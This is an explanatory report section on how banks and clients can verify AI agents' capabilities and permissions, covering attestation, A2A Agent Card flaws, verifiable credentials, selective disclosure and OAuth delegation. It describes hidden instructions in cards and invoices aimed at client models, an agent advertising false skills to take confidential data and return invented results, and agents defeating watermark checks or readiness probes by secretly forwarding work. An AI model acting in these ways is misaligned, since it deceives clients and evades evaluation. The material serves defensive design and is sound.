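RFC Editor's *RFC 9334* (2023) names the roles in this exchange. The Attester produces Evidence about itself, the Verifier appraises the Evidence, and the Relying Party uses the result to decide whether to trust the Attester. One of its examples is a bank that refuses to deal with a system that isn't known to be in a good state. Here the firm's server would be the Attester and the bank the Relying Party. The Verifier could be an independent service that compares the server's hashes with those in the signed manifest, which would give the bank evidence about the files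 without sending it the files themselves.

This evidence has gaps. A rented model runs on its provider's hardware, which would need its own attestation. The hardware's hashes may cover only what the server loaded at startup, so the firm has to make sure that skills loaded later are also measured. An attacker's instructions inside an invoice reach the agent as data, so they can change what the agent does without changing any program listed in the manifest.

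### Why a claim can still be false

Suppose the IT department mistakenly enters €500 in the `can` line, although the payment tool accepts €50,000. The signature is valid because the department did sign that figure. The file hashes match, the provenance is accurate and the server runs the listed software. These checks miss the error because they only compare records with each other or with software, and don't test whether the payment tool accepts a request for €501.

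Attestations make a good test more useful. If the evaluator records the manifest's hash in the test report, the bank can confirm that the report concerns the agent it is dealing with. Similarly, if someone has read the payment tool's code and found a ceiling of €500, a matching hash of the running code shows that the finding holds for this copy too. The in-toto format can also carry a signed statement of a test's result. But signing the result doesn't make a careless test more reliable, and the provider of a rented model can change it without changing its name or any hash in the manifest.

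### Self-asserted skills in A2A

*A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) examines whether A2A lets clients check the skills that agents advertise. The September 2026 analysis covers the text of A2A version 1.0.0, not any particular product, so the flaws it describes could affect every product that follows that version.

Language models extracted 929 statements from the specification, in one pass for data definitions and another for rules about behaviour. Of these, 283 described states or changes of state, such as a task moving from "working" to "completed". The researchers combined these 283 statements into a map of 37 states and 76 transitions. A model then looked for missing checks in the map and proposed attacks. An attack passed verification only if it followed a possible path through the map and no rule in the specification could prevent it. The researchers assumed that everyone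 obeyed every rule and switched on every optional protection, including card signing.

Five runs produced 17 suspected flaws, and the automated verification rejected one. Three of the researchers reviewed the other 16, confirming 11, rejecting four as false alarms and finding one duplicate. Excluding the duplicate, the method's precision was 11 out of 15, or 73.3%. The researchers also report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 84.6%. At that precision, an F1 score of 84.6% requires 100% recall. That recall can only refer to flaws among the 17 candidates, because nobody knows how many flaws the specification contains and the method may have missed some.

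The map seems to have helped. A model given only the specification's text proposed nine attacks in two runs, and all nine failed verification, mostly because they broke existing rules.

All the skills in an A2A Agent Card are self-declared, and the protocol provides no way to verify them, even if the publisher signs the card. Lotfi and colleagues describe an agent that advertises a false skill in a sensitive field. A client chooses the agent, logs in and sends it confidential data. The agent keeps the data and returns an invented result, without breaking any of the protocol's rules. The researchers confirmed the gap in a machine-checked model but leave attacks on running agents to future work.

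Arguably, this isn't a flaw in the protocol. A web shop's security certificate doesn't prove that the shop will deliver the goods, and few people would blame the certificate for a dishonest shop. But a shopper can read reviews and hesitate, while an A2A client may choose an agent and send it data without anyone checking. Clients therefore need other evidence, whether or not A2A provides it. Lotfi and colleagues propose optional signed statements about skills from third parties, whose keys the client must already trust. They accept that these statements wouldn't guarantee how an agent behaves once it starts work.

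Several of the other ten flaws concern access, and the researchers reported the two they considered most severe to A2A's maintainers. In one, a client that knows the identifier of another client's conversation can add a task to it and receive answers based on the other client's data. In the other, the original user's identity gets lost as a task passes through several agents. An agent in the middle can then ask for a login, and the user can't tell where the request came from.

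### Manipulated cards on the public internet

The survey by Guirao Aguilera and colleagues gives some idea of how often publishers misuse these descriptions. They requested an Agent Card from each of 36.1 million domains, taken from a March 2026 index of the web, and found 310 valid cards. Two people independently labelled each card as benign, suspicious or malicious. They agreed on 300 cards (96.8%), and all ten disagreements were over whether a card was benign or suspicious. After discussion, they settled on 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious.

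The labels concern only the text of each card, because nobody tested whether the agents could do what their cards claimed. The paper doesn't report how many cards were signed.

Many published cards are unreadable to a client that follows the specification, so a signature on them is of little use. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (August 2026) found cards from 65 organisations, but such a client could read only ten. Some of the others had a list in `capabilities`, where the specification requires an object.

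Guirao Aguilera and colleagues sort manipulations into ten types with three purposes:

- **Influencing the choice of agent:** hidden instructions to the client's model, biased claims about quality, and instructions aimed at the software that screens cards.
- **Misrepresenting capabilities:** false or exaggerated skills, skills that are harmless alone but dangerous together, and skills unrelated to the agent's stated purpose.
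- **Avoiding detection:** disguised characters, large amounts of irrelevant text, misleading web addresses, and missing or contradictory fields.

Their validator, SECCARD, looks for these before a client contacts the agent. It first checks that the card has the required fields. Fixed rules then score warning signs such as invisible characters, unsupported performance figures and skills that don't fit the description. Separately, a language model assesses the card's meaning. The model has no tools or memory, so a card that deceives it can't make it take any other action. The client decides what to do with the results.

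To test the judge, the researchers took 60 benign cards from the survey and made ten manipulated copies of each, one for each type of manipulation. The best of nine models, GPT-5.5, caught 97.0% of the 600 manipulated cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals (1.7%). With so few originals, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 9%. In the full survey, which gives a better estimate, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 5.0% of the 282 benign cards and caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious ones. Of the 39 cards it flagged, 14 were benign.

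On the separate set of synthetic cards, scores ranged from 25.8% for Mistral Nemo, a small model run locally, to 92.3% for GPT-5.5. A model that catches more untrustworthy cards can also reject more honest agents. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 untrustworthy cards in the survey but also flagged 45.7% of the benign ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite flagged only 0.7% of the benign cards but missed five of the 28. A client that sends every flagged card to a person could tolerate some false alarms, but with Haiku that person would have to review about half of all cards.

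Even the best judge can detect a false claim only if it looks wrong from the text alone. If the invoice agent's card listed a payment limit of €500, the judge would have no reason to doubt it and no way to discover that the tool accepts €50,000.

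## Issuing capability claims as verifiable credentials

The firm signs the invoice agent's manifest, so the bank receives the evaluator's test results only through the firm. If the evaluator signs the results separately, the firm can't inflate them before passing them on. But the bank may deal with agents from many firms and evaluators, so its software needs a common format for signed results.

A verifiable credential is a signed set of claims in a standard format, which a recipient can check without contacting the signer each time. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley et al., 2025) defines the format and became a Recommendation of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, on 15 May 2025. One of its everyday comparisons is a driving licence, which confirms that someone can drive. A licence also gives permission to drive, so it combines the two kinds of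 fact that an agent's record should keep separate. The format accepts both kinds, but the credential below contains only a capability claim.

### One credential, from the evaluator to the bank

The issuer, here the outside evaluator, makes the claims and signs them. The invoice agent is the subject, because the claims are about it, and also the holder, because it stores and presents the credential. The bank checks the credential, so it is the verifier, which RFC 9334 would call the Relying Party. The holder and the subject can differ. For example, a parent can hold a child's credentials, and the firm could hold the agent's.

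The evaluator has run the agent on 200 old invoices and counted 192 correct payments. Before signing anything, it hashes the files it tested and compares the hashes with those in the firm's manifest. It then issues this invented credential:

```json
{
  "type": ["VerifiableCredential", "InvoiceTestCredential"],
  "issuer": "did:example:evaluator",
  "validFrom": "2026-11-03T00:00:00Z",
  "validUntil": "2027-02-02T00:00:00Z",
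  "credentialSubject": {
    "id": "did:example:invoice-agent-7",
    "manifest": "hash 83be...",
    "task": "pay supplier invoices",
    "attempts": 200,
    "correct": 192
  },
  "evidence": [{
    "type": "TestReport",
    "report": "test-report-118, hash 9c1e..."
  }],
  "proof": {
    "type": "DataIntegrityProof",
    "cryptosuite": "ecdsa-rdfc-2019",
    "verificationMethod": "did:example:evaluator#key-1",
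    "proofPurpose": "assertionMethod",
    "proofValue": "z7Qm..."
  }
}
```

The example leaves out `@context`, a required list that links the field names to published definitions. Without shared definitions, one evaluator might count a payment as `correct` if the amount was right, while another might also require the right payee.

The claims are in `credentialSubject`, where `id` identifies the agent and the other lines give its properties. The `manifest` line ties the result to one set of files. If the report contains the manifest's hash, the firm should remove the report's hash from the manifest's `evidence` line, because otherwise each file would have to be finished before the other. The credential's own `evidence` line points to the report, which describes the harness, the prompts and the eight failures. Optional fields can hold terms of use, a schema for checking the data, a renewal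 service and a way to find out whether the issuer has withdrawn the credential.

The `proof` field contains the signature. Within it, `verificationMethod` identifies the evaluator's key, and `cryptosuite` names the method used to put the claims into canonical form and sign them. The value `assertionMethod` means the signature was made to assert claims, not to log somebody in. An issuer can instead wrap the whole credential in a signed token, which makes `proof` unnecessary.

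The bank's software verifies that the credential is authentic and current. The bank still has to decide whether it trusts this evaluator and whether 192 out of 200 is good enough. Sporny and colleagues call this second step validation and leave its rules to each verifier.

### Finding the agent's key

Anyone with a copy of the credential could present it, so the bank must also check that it is dealing with `did:example:invoice-agent-7`. This is a decentralised identifier (DID), which software can look up, or "resolve", to find a document listing the agent's public keys.

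AgentDID, a prototype by Xu and colleagues, shows how this works for agents. Whoever controls the agent creates two pairs of keys and registers the identifier on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. The administrative key can change the identifier's document. The agent holds only the operational key, which signs its messages, so an attacker who took over the agent could impersonate it but couldn't replace its keys. The document lists the administrative key under `capabilityInvocation`, where "capability" has its older sense of permission.

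When the agent contacts the bank, the exchange runs as follows:

1. The bank sends the agent a random number that it hasn't used before.
2. The agent signs the number and the credential together with its operational key. The result is a verifiable presentation.
3. The bank resolves the agent's identifier, finds the operational key and checks the signature and the number.
4. The bank confirms that the evaluator is on its list of trusted issuers and checks the evaluator's signature on the credential.
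5. The bank checks that the credential's subject is the agent that signed the presentation, and that the credential hasn't expired.

The subject check prevents another agent from using a stolen credential. But the firm could still give the operational key to a different agent, and the bank would then accept test results for software that isn't paying the invoices. To detect this, the bank would need evidence of which files the server is running, such as a hardware attestation that matches the manifest.

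### What an outside issuer adds

Before signing a credential, an AgentDID issuer is supposed to confirm who controls the agent, send test queries to each tool the agent claims to have, and run a benchmark suited to the agent's field. To confirm which model the agent uses, the issuer sends a new prompt and checks the reply for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern. This check works only if the model's provider adds a watermark. An agent could also defeat it by forwarding that one prompt to the expected model and using a cheaper model for everything else.

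The firm can sign its own manifest without doing any of this, but the evaluator's signature means the bank doesn't have to rely on the firm's word alone for the results.

Xu and colleagues give an example of a credential for benchmark results. It names version 0.2 of AgentBench, a set of tests for agents, and reports these scores out of 1:

| Entry | Score |
|---|---|
| Planning | 0.82 |
| Tool use in a web shop | 0.75 |
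| Operating a computer system | 0.68 |
| Lateral thinking | 0.89 |
| Overall | 0.785 |

These scores illustrate the format and are not measurements of any agent. The overall score is the plain average of the other four, and the link to the full report is a placeholder.

The credential also includes a hash of the test data, which would let the bank confirm that two agents faced the same questions. But it omits the harness, the number of attempts and the agent's software version. The bank also couldn't learn from any of these scores how often the agent misreads an invoice. An evaluator could add the missing details, because the W3C format allows extra fields.

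In AgentDID's tests, registering an identifier took 15.37 seconds on average, measured over 100 consecutive registrations on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. AgentDID estimates that each registration would have cost $0.88 on the main network. Each credential took up about 1.23 kilobytes. A complete exchange between two agents took about 13.5 seconds, whether one pair or 50 pairs ran at the same time, and roughly half of that time was spent checking identity and credentials. With 50 pairs, the system completed 3.25 exchanges per second. A 13-second exchange is acceptable once before an agent spends a day paying invoices, but it is too slow to repeat before every tool call.

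None of these experiments tested whether the credentials were accurate. The prototype's issuer filled in stored templates and signed them, without running a benchmark. The accompanying security proof assumes that issuers do their job correctly, so it doesn't cover careless or dishonest ones.

A readiness probe took up much of the remaining time in the exchange. It tests the agent on the spot because a credential may be months old. The agent must summarise a new passage, fetch the date and compute the passage's hash before a deadline. A correct answer shows that something at the other end can do these tasks now. An agent that secretly passed the work to another agent would also succeed. This doesn't count as forgery in the security proof, where readiness is defined by behaviour that the verifier can observe.

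*TessIndex* (2026) proposes a way to rely less on any single issuer. An agent performs a sample task inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that protects running software from interference. Published rules determine whether the outputs pass, and a group of computers must agree on the result before the agent's status becomes "Verified". For the invoice agent, a rule could check that the payment equals the invoice total, but a rule that recognises a forged invoice would be much harder to write. One sample task also can't show how often the agent fails.

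### The Agent Badge

AGNTCY uses the same W3C format for a much weaker credential, the Agent Badge, which contains an agent's own description. The layout in AGNTCY's *Agent Badge* puts the agent's identifier and its complete A2A Agent Card in the `credentialSubject` field. For the invoice agent, the firm would sign a badge containing a description it wrote itself, "Reads supplier invoices and pays them".

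To check the badge, the bank looks up the agent's identifier and gets a file called ResolverMetadata, which holds the keys. A valid signature shows which organisation issued the badge and that nobody has changed it. AGNTCY describes trusting that issuer as "a separate policy call".

The badge therefore reliably links the agent's identifier to its card, but gives the bank no evidence that the card is accurate. The bank's software might obscure this by displaying "credential verified" for both the badge and the evaluator's test result. A simple safeguard is to compare the issuer with the agent's owner and mark every claim as self-declared if they match. If they differ, the bank still needs to know whether the issuer tested the agent or just copied its description, and the `evidence` field is the natural place to state this.

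AGNTCY's *Verifiable Credentials* lists agent definitions, deployment configurations and authorisation assertions as subjects for its credentials, but not test results. AGNTCY's materials are also inconsistent about how many badges an agent can have. Its August 2026 blog post describes one per identifier, but its documentation allows several, for instance to cover different versions. If an agent can have several, a verifier has to check whether it is seeing the right one.

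### Revealing one skill and hiding the rest

A supplier needs to know that the agent pays invoices, but not how it looks for fraud. The firm can't just delete the fraud-detection skill from a signed card, because the signature would no longer match.

*Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) specifies SD-JWT, which lets a holder reveal only some fields of a credential. The issuer signs hashes of the fields that the holder may want to hide, and the holder later chooses which of them to reveal. The specification, RFC 9901, became a proposed internet standard in November 2025.

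Suppose a registry issues the invoice agent's card, which has three skills: paying invoices, comparing prices and checking for fraud. For each skill, the registry picks a random string, called a salt, and computes

d = SHA-256(b64([salt, skill]))

where b64 is the same text encoding as in the manifest's signature. The signed card contains only the three hashes:

```json
{
  "iss": "registry.example",
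  "sub": "example-firm:invoice-agent-7",
  "name": "Invoice agent",
  "_sd_alg": "sha-256",
  "skills": [{"...": "a81f"}, {"...": "5d02"}, {"...": "e7c4"}],
  "cnf": {"jwk": "public key 60d9"}
}
```

The example shortens the hashes and the key and leaves out the dates. The three dots are part of the standard and mark a list entry that the holder can hide. The registry also gives the agent the three pairs of salt and skill, called disclosures.

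The agent sends the supplier the signed card and the disclosure for paying invoices. The supplier's software hashes that disclosure, gets `a81f` and finds it on the card, which proves that the registry signed this skill. The supplier cannot read the other two skills. Without the salts, it could hash likely phrases, such as "checks for fraud", until one matched. The supplier can still see that two entries are hidden, although the standard lets an issuer disguise the number by adding dummy hashes.

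The agent then signs a short message with the key that `cnf` identifies. The message names the intended recipient and includes the time and a hash of everything the agent is sending. The supplier therefore can't pass the card on to the bank and pose as the agent.

*SD Agent* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026) applies this method to A2A Agent Cards. Version 02 of the draft is dated 28 February 2026 and expired on 1 September. It requires verifiers to reject signed messages more than five minutes old. Its worked example uses a single hash for the whole skills list, so the agent has to reveal all its skills or none. But the draft also proposes showing the public only the skills' names, which would require separate hashes for the other details.

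The draft has other problems that a developer should fix before using it:

- **Repeated salts.** The examples use the same salt for every field, although the text calls for different ones. A supplier who saw one disclosure would know the salt and could start guessing the hidden fields.
- **Mismatched hashes.** The registry hashes the encoded disclosure, but the instructions tell verifiers to hash the decoded one. Software that followed both would reject valid cards.
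- **Traceable agents.** The draft promises that recipients can't link an agent's separate appearances. But the agent's identifier is always visible and stays the same on every card, so two suppliers could compare it and see that they dealt with the same agent.

### Withheld results

The evaluator's credential already omits an unfavourable result, the rerun with 189 correct payments. The bank sees only the result with 192 correct payments unless it opens the report.

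A holder can also withhold whole credentials. Suppose the bank requires at least 195 correct payments out of 200. An agent that handles 96% of invoices correctly has about a 19% chance of reaching that score in one test. If the firm orders five tests with different invoices and presents only the best result, the chance rises to about 64%. The credential would still pass every check because it would be genuine.

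The bank can respond by listing the claims it requires and assuming the worst about any that are missing. If no credential includes a payment ceiling, the bank should assume the agent has no ceiling. This works well for facts that every payment agent can supply, but it doesn't reveal how many tests the firm ordered.

Issuers decide which fields a holder may hide, so an evaluator should put successes, failures and reruns in one field that is always visible. It could also number the tests before they begin, so that the bank would know to ask for the others if it saw a credential marked "test 4 of 5". But a firm could get around this by ordering one test from each of five evaluators. To prevent that, the evaluators would need a shared register of tests, which might reveal the firm's plans to competitors.

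*Foresight Arena* (2026) proposes a public record for agents that make forecasts. Their predictions and scores go on a blockchain, so a buyer can recompute the whole history, which the paper says "cannot be selectively reported". This suits forecasts because everyone eventually learns what happened. It suits invoices much less because the firm has to keep them confidential. A developer could also enter ten agents and advertise only the most successful one. An agent with a bad record could start again under a new identifier, which in AgentDID would cost less than a dollar. A verifier should therefore ask about the owner's other agents and give little credit to a very short history.

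For important claims, the bank could run its own test with invoices it made up. It would choose the number of attempts and see every result, so the firm couldn't hide any. The main objection is that the bank would have to repeat the work for every agent.

### Who could issue these credentials

AgentDID requires a list of trusted issuers but doesn't explain how to compile it. Nandakumar and Jennings treat the workings of their registries as out of scope, and AGNTCY lets each verifier decide which issuers to trust. The formats therefore work only if someone else makes that decision.

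Users of a credential must trust its issuer more when the issuer's test is harder to repeat. Anyone with access to the payment tool can check its €50,000 ceiling by requesting €50,001, so the supplier's own claim may be enough, especially if the bank sometimes checks it. An error rate on invoices takes more work to reproduce. A claim that the agent ignores instructions hidden in attachments is the hardest to rely on, because its value depends on how skilfully the evaluator tried to deceive the agent.

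Every likely issuer has a conflict of interest. The developer can test the model most thoroughly, but it also wants to sell it. The firm wants the bank to accept its agent. An outside evaluator is more independent, but if firms choose and pay their evaluators, one that fails too many agents may lose customers. The bank could choose the evaluator, or an industry body could assign one at random from an approved list while the firm still pays. Either arrangement would make it harder for a firm to seek out a lenient evaluator, though neither would ensure that the evaluator is competent.

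**Accreditation** addresses whether an evaluator is competent. In other fields, an outside body checks a testing laboratory's staff, equipment and methods, often against ISO/IEC 17025. An accreditor for agent tests could issue a verifiable credential with the evaluator as its subject, so the bank could trust a few accreditors instead of keeping a list of every evaluator. The credential should name the tests it covers, because an evaluator that is good at measuring programming skill may know little about payment fraud. Accreditation tends to favour established methods, which is a drawback when models and attacks change every few months. An accredited evaluator can still make a mistake in a particular test.

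**Liability** would give issuers a reason to be careful, but the law is unsettled. Otsuka and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents. The EU's AI Act classifies systems by risk but doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its delegated authority. The bank may also have no contract with the evaluator, since the firm ordered the test.

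It is reasonable to hold an evaluator liable for whether it ran the test as described and reported all the results, but not for everything the agent does afterwards. An evaluator that had to cover every later loss would probably charge a great deal or refuse to certify payment agents, while one with no liability would risk only its reputation. The credential's terms-of-use field could link to a promise of this limited liability, although a court would decide how far the promise was enforceable.

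### What a bank could use in 2026

The W3C format and SD-JWT are published standards, so the evaluator could sign a credential for the invoice agent today. AGNTCY has released software that issues and checks Agent Badges. Companies also sell identity checks for agents. Otsuka and colleagues cite Vouched's "Know Your Agent" product, which applies bank-style customer checks to software, but they found that products in this market use incompatible credential formats and rely on different authorities. The more ambitious designs are still at an early stage. AgentDID is a research prototype, the draft for Agent Cards has expired, and *TessIndex* is a proposal.

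*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews what Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offer customers of their model services. All four publish descriptions of their evaluations, but none provides results with cryptographic attestation. Ansari rates providing such results as "requires R&D", which means roughly five to ten years of work. That estimate seems too pessimistic for a signed test report, which needs no new technology, but more plausible for proof that a particular model produced a particular score. The four companies also don't offer hardware attestation through their customer interfaces, so an evaluator can't use it to check a rented model.

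A credential is still useful to the bank if the bank already knows the evaluator and the two have agreed on the test. If the bank has never heard of the evaluator, it should treat the agent's score as unconfirmed, test the payment ceiling itself and set its own cap on the account.

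## Granting and delegating permission

The bank can see from the evaluator's credential that the invoice agent paid 192 of 200 test invoices correctly, but the credential doesn't let the agent pay anybody. To make payments, the agent needs a grant from the finance department. The grant must be precise enough for a payment system to apply it without anyone having to ask the department what it meant.

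### What a grant has to contain

The permission part of the firm's record covers the grantor, the agent, the action, the limits and the hours. A complete grant also includes the account, the person the agent is acting for, the purpose, and whether the agent may pass the permission on.

| Item | For the invoice agent | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants | Finance department | Anyone at the firm could approve payments |
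| To which agent | `example-firm:invoice-agent-7` | Another agent could use the grant |
| For whom | A named clerk | Nobody can tell whose limits apply |
| Action and resource | Start transfers from the supplier account | The agent could pay from the payroll account |
| Limits | Suppliers on list 12, €500 a payment, €2,000 a day | One error could cost €50,000 |
| Purpose | Paying invoices for goods received | A gift to a listed supplier would look legitimate |
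| Expiry | 16:00 the same day | The grant could still work next year |
| Passing on | Once, to the firm's own agents | Nobody can tell whether a sub-agent's payment is legitimate |

When an agent serves several people, it is harder to say whom it acts for. South notes that OAuth was designed for individual users and that no popular protocol supports an agent shared by people with different rights. If two clerks responsible for different cost centres both use the invoice agent, the firm should issue a separate grant for each clerk. Otherwise, one clerk could have a bill paid from the other's budget.

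Purpose is the hardest item for software to check. A payment system can compare a €320 payment with a €500 limit, but it can't determine from the transfer whether the goods arrived. A stated purpose still helps an auditor show that a payment was improper even if it was within every limit.

### Writing the grant as an OAuth request

Under OAuth, the firm runs an authorisation server that issues access tokens, and the agent presents a token with each payment request. The simplest way to limit a token is with a scope, such as `payments.write`. But a scope is only a name, with no separate fields for an amount or a list of suppliers. A developer could put the limits in the name, as in `pay-list12-max500-day2000`. But covering every combination of ten possible per-payment limits, ten daily limits and twenty supplier lists would take 2,000 names, and every service would need its own rules for reading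 them.

Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396, published in 2023), address this with a field called `authorization_details`, which holds a list of JSON objects. Their payment example authorises a single transfer with an exact amount and account number. The invoice agent needs permission for payments that nobody can list in advance, so the firm has to define its own type of request:

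```json
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "https://example.com/supplier-payment",
  "locations": ["https://pay.example.com/transfers"],
  "actions": ["initiate"],
  "identifier": "supplier-account",
  "payees": "supplier-list-12",
  "maxPerPayment": {"currency": "EUR", "amount": "500.00"},
  "maxPerDay": {"currency": "EUR", "amount": "2000.00"},
  "onBehalfOf": "clerk-22",
  "purpose": "pay invoices for goods received",
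  "maxDelegations": 1
}]
```

The standard requires `type`, which determines what else the object may contain. It also defines `locations`, `actions` and `identifier` for general use. The firm invented the other fields. The grantor and the agent don't appear in the object because OAuth handles them elsewhere. The agent identifies itself when it makes the request, and a finance officer logs in to approve it. The expiry is also separate. The server can end the grant at 16:00 and, until then, issue tokens that last only a few minutes each.

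The server must reject any request with an unknown type or field. If someone misspells `maxPerDay`, for example, the request fails. A server that accepted unknown fields might ignore the misspelled one and issue a token with no daily limit.

A request can contain several objects, and their permissions add up. Suppose finance adds a second object that lets the agent pay the landlord, also with a limit of €2,000 a day. The agent could then spend €4,000 a day, unless the type's definition makes the objects share one limit.

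Both sides also have to know the type. Zehavi (2026) notes that RFC 9396 provides no machine-readable way to describe a type, so companies have to agree on each one privately. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, Zehavi's June draft, would let software look up the description. It has been submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. For now, a bank that did not recognize `supplier-payment` would have to refuse the request.

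Few finance officers will want to write permissions in JSON. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) suggest that the user describe the permission in plain language, a model translate it into structured rules, and the user check the result. They consider plain language too ambiguous to serve as the only control. For example, "small invoices from our regular suppliers" could mean invoices up to €500 from suppliers on list 12, or up to €1,000 from anyone the firm has paid twice. They leave the reliability of the translation to later work, so the officer should check the figures in the rules and not a model's summary of them.

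### Passing part of the permission on

Suppose the invoice agent hands the utility bills to a sub-agent. It could share its own token, but as with any shared key, the payment system couldn't tell the two agents apart. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693, 2020) calls this impersonation. Bucci and colleagues compare it to telling a friend your secret code for a nightclub, because you can't shut your friend out without changing your own code. With delegation, the sub-agent keeps its own identity, and finance can cancel its permission separately.

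A delegated permission may be narrower than the original but never wider, a rule known as attenuation. If the invoice agent may pay up to €500 and gives the sub-agent a token for €300, the sub-agent may spend

min(500, 300) = €300

a payment. If the sub-agent's token claims €800, the sub-agent may still spend only

min(500, 800) = €500.

Other limits narrow in a similar way. If list 12 includes four of the five utilities named in the sub-agent's token, the sub-agent may pay only those four. Even if the token is set to expire at 18:00, it stops working at 16:00, when the original grant ends.

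A payment system could also reject the €800 token altogether. This is safer, since a token for more than its parent allows points to a mistake or an attack. However, rejecting it would leave the utility bills unpaid even if the error were harmless.

Daily limits need more care. The invoice agent could give two sub-agents €2,000 a day each without either delegation exceeding the original limit, but the three agents together could then spend €6,000 a day. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) describes a travel agent with a budget of $5,000 that gives a flight-booking agent $1,500 of it. If it gave four agents $1,500 each, every delegation would pass a check that it is smaller than the original budget, but the total would be $6,000. The payment system therefore has to count all spending under a grant against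 one total, or the invoice agent has to divide the allowance, for example into €1,200 and €800.

Software also has no general way to tell whether one request is narrower than another. Lodderstedt and colleagues point out that permission to write includes permission to read in some systems but not in others, so a server that only compares the text of two requests can get the answer wrong. Whoever defines the `supplier-payment` type should also specify how to compare two requests of that type.

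Bucci and colleagues argue that banning delegation entirely, as finance might prefer, makes systems less secure, because an agent that needs help can share its secret key or forward the sub-agent's requests as its own. The logs would then show the invoice agent making payments that the sub-agent had chosen. Keeping the key out of the agent's reach prevents sharing but not forwarding. Allowing one step of delegation, to the firm's own agents, gives the invoice agent a legitimate way to get help and keeps the record accurate.

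### Access tokens and token exchange

OAuth's token exchange lets the invoice agent obtain a narrower token for its sub-agent:

1. The invoice agent logs in to the firm's authorisation server and sends its own token and one that identifies the sub-agent.
2. The server checks both tokens and decides whether its policy allows the delegation.
3. If so, it issues a new token with a limit of €300. The token names the person the agents are working for and, in a field called `act`, the sub-agent.
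4. The sub-agent presents the new token to the payment system.

The invoice agent should make the request itself, because a sub-agent given the €500 token to exchange could spend with it instead. The server should also require the login in the first step. Jones and colleagues warn that without it, anyone who stole a token could exchange it for others.

The standard permits narrower tokens but doesn't require them, so the firm's server determines whether the sub-agent's token grants less access than the invoice agent's. The two tokens also have no lasting link unless the firm builds one, so if finance cancels the invoice agent's token, the sub-agent's may keep working until it expires.

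In OAuth, `act` can also list earlier agents in a delegation chain. Deville's article for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, *Authorising Autonomous Agents at Scale*, therefore goes too far in claiming that OAuth has no concept of such chains. But Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a June draft, that the standard has no common rules for extending or validating the list. McGuinness (2026) writes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an April draft, that there is also no consistent way to represent delegation across different kinds of token. Two companies could therefore both support `act` and still be unable to check each other's chains.

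### Delegation credentials

South, Marro and colleagues propose three linked tokens. An ordinary login service issues the first, which identifies the user. The second describes the agent and can include its capabilities and limitations. The user signs the third, the delegation token, which contains the permission, its expiry and references to the other two, such as their hashes. This token can include an address where a service can check whether the user has cancelled the permission.

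This separates what the agent can do from what it may do, much as the firm's two-part record does. The main practical difference from ordinary OAuth is that the person who delegates also signs. A bank could then verify that a finance officer approved the payments without relying on the firm's server. But every officer who grants permissions would need to have a signing key and keep it safe.

The tokens can also go into a verifiable credential, so the bank doesn't have to depend on a single login service. South and colleagues caution that existing login software can already renew tokens, cancel them and restrict each one to a single recipient, and that developers who switched entirely to verifiable credentials would have to rebuild these features. They expect combining the two to work best.

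*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the agent prove both that it is running its registered code and that its user has given it permission. The bank could then detect whether a firm had given a valid delegation token to different software.

### Capability tokens

A capability token gives permission to whoever can validly present it, so its holder can often delegate without contacting a server. Macaroons, which Google researchers introduced in 2014, do this with keyed hashes. HMAC(k, m) is a hash of the message m that only someone with the key k can compute. The payment system chooses a secret key k and computes

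s₀ = HMAC(k, grant number)

It then adds finance's limit, using s₀ as the next key:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "at most €500")

The invoice agent receives s₁, the grant number and the limit. To delegate, it adds a limit of its own:

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "at most €300")

The invoice agent gives the sub-agent the grant number, both limits and s₂, but not s₁. The payment system recomputes the sequence from k and makes a payment only if it meets every limit on the list, so the sub-agent can pay up to €300. If the invoice agent had written "at most €800" instead, the €500 limit would still apply. The sub-agent can't remove the €300 limit because it would need s₁, which it can't work out from s₂.

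The method is fast, but only someone with k can check a macaroon, so it works best when the service that issued the macaroon also checks it. UCAN (User Controlled Authorization Network), a community specification, uses digital signatures. Each holder signs the next delegation with its own secret key, so anyone with the public keys can check the whole chain. Bucci and colleagues note that signatures take more computation than keyed hashes, especially in long chains.

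An ordinary macaroon also works for anyone who steals it, and an attacker may be able to trick an agent into revealing one. Subramanian and Sengupta's proposal of September 2026 therefore ties each token to an agent's identity. A service can check this identity the same way a bank checks who is presenting a verifiable credential. A separate program, the wallet, holds the keys and signs for the agent, so the keys never appear in the text the model reads. However, under the proposal a service "may" require this proof of identity but doesn't have to, and a service that skipped it would accept a stolen token.

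In Subramanian and Sengupta's travel example, the agents first receive tokens that let them reserve seats and rooms but not pay. Once the user approves the plan, the coordinating agent cancels these tokens and issues new ones that allow payment of the exact amounts. The invoice agent could handle larger bills the same way, preparing each payment under one token and sending it only with a second token, issued after a clerk approves. Subramanian and Sengupta report no measurements, so the design's overhead and reliability are unknown.

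They also acknowledge that a token checked entirely offline, like an embedded grant, is very hard to cancel. Their suggestions include tokens that last five minutes and a lookup of every earlier grant in the chain. They consider the delay acceptable in most cases, but both methods require network access, which removes much of the advantage of offline checking.

### Choosing between them

| | Offline checking | Use across organisations | Revocation | Maturity |
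|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth with token exchange | Possible if the token is signed, but each delegation needs the server | Needs an arrangement between servers | Exchanged tokens may outlive the original | Published standards |
| Delegation credentials | Possible if the service has the keys | Any service that trusts the login service or credential issuer | Expiry or an online check | 2025 proposal |
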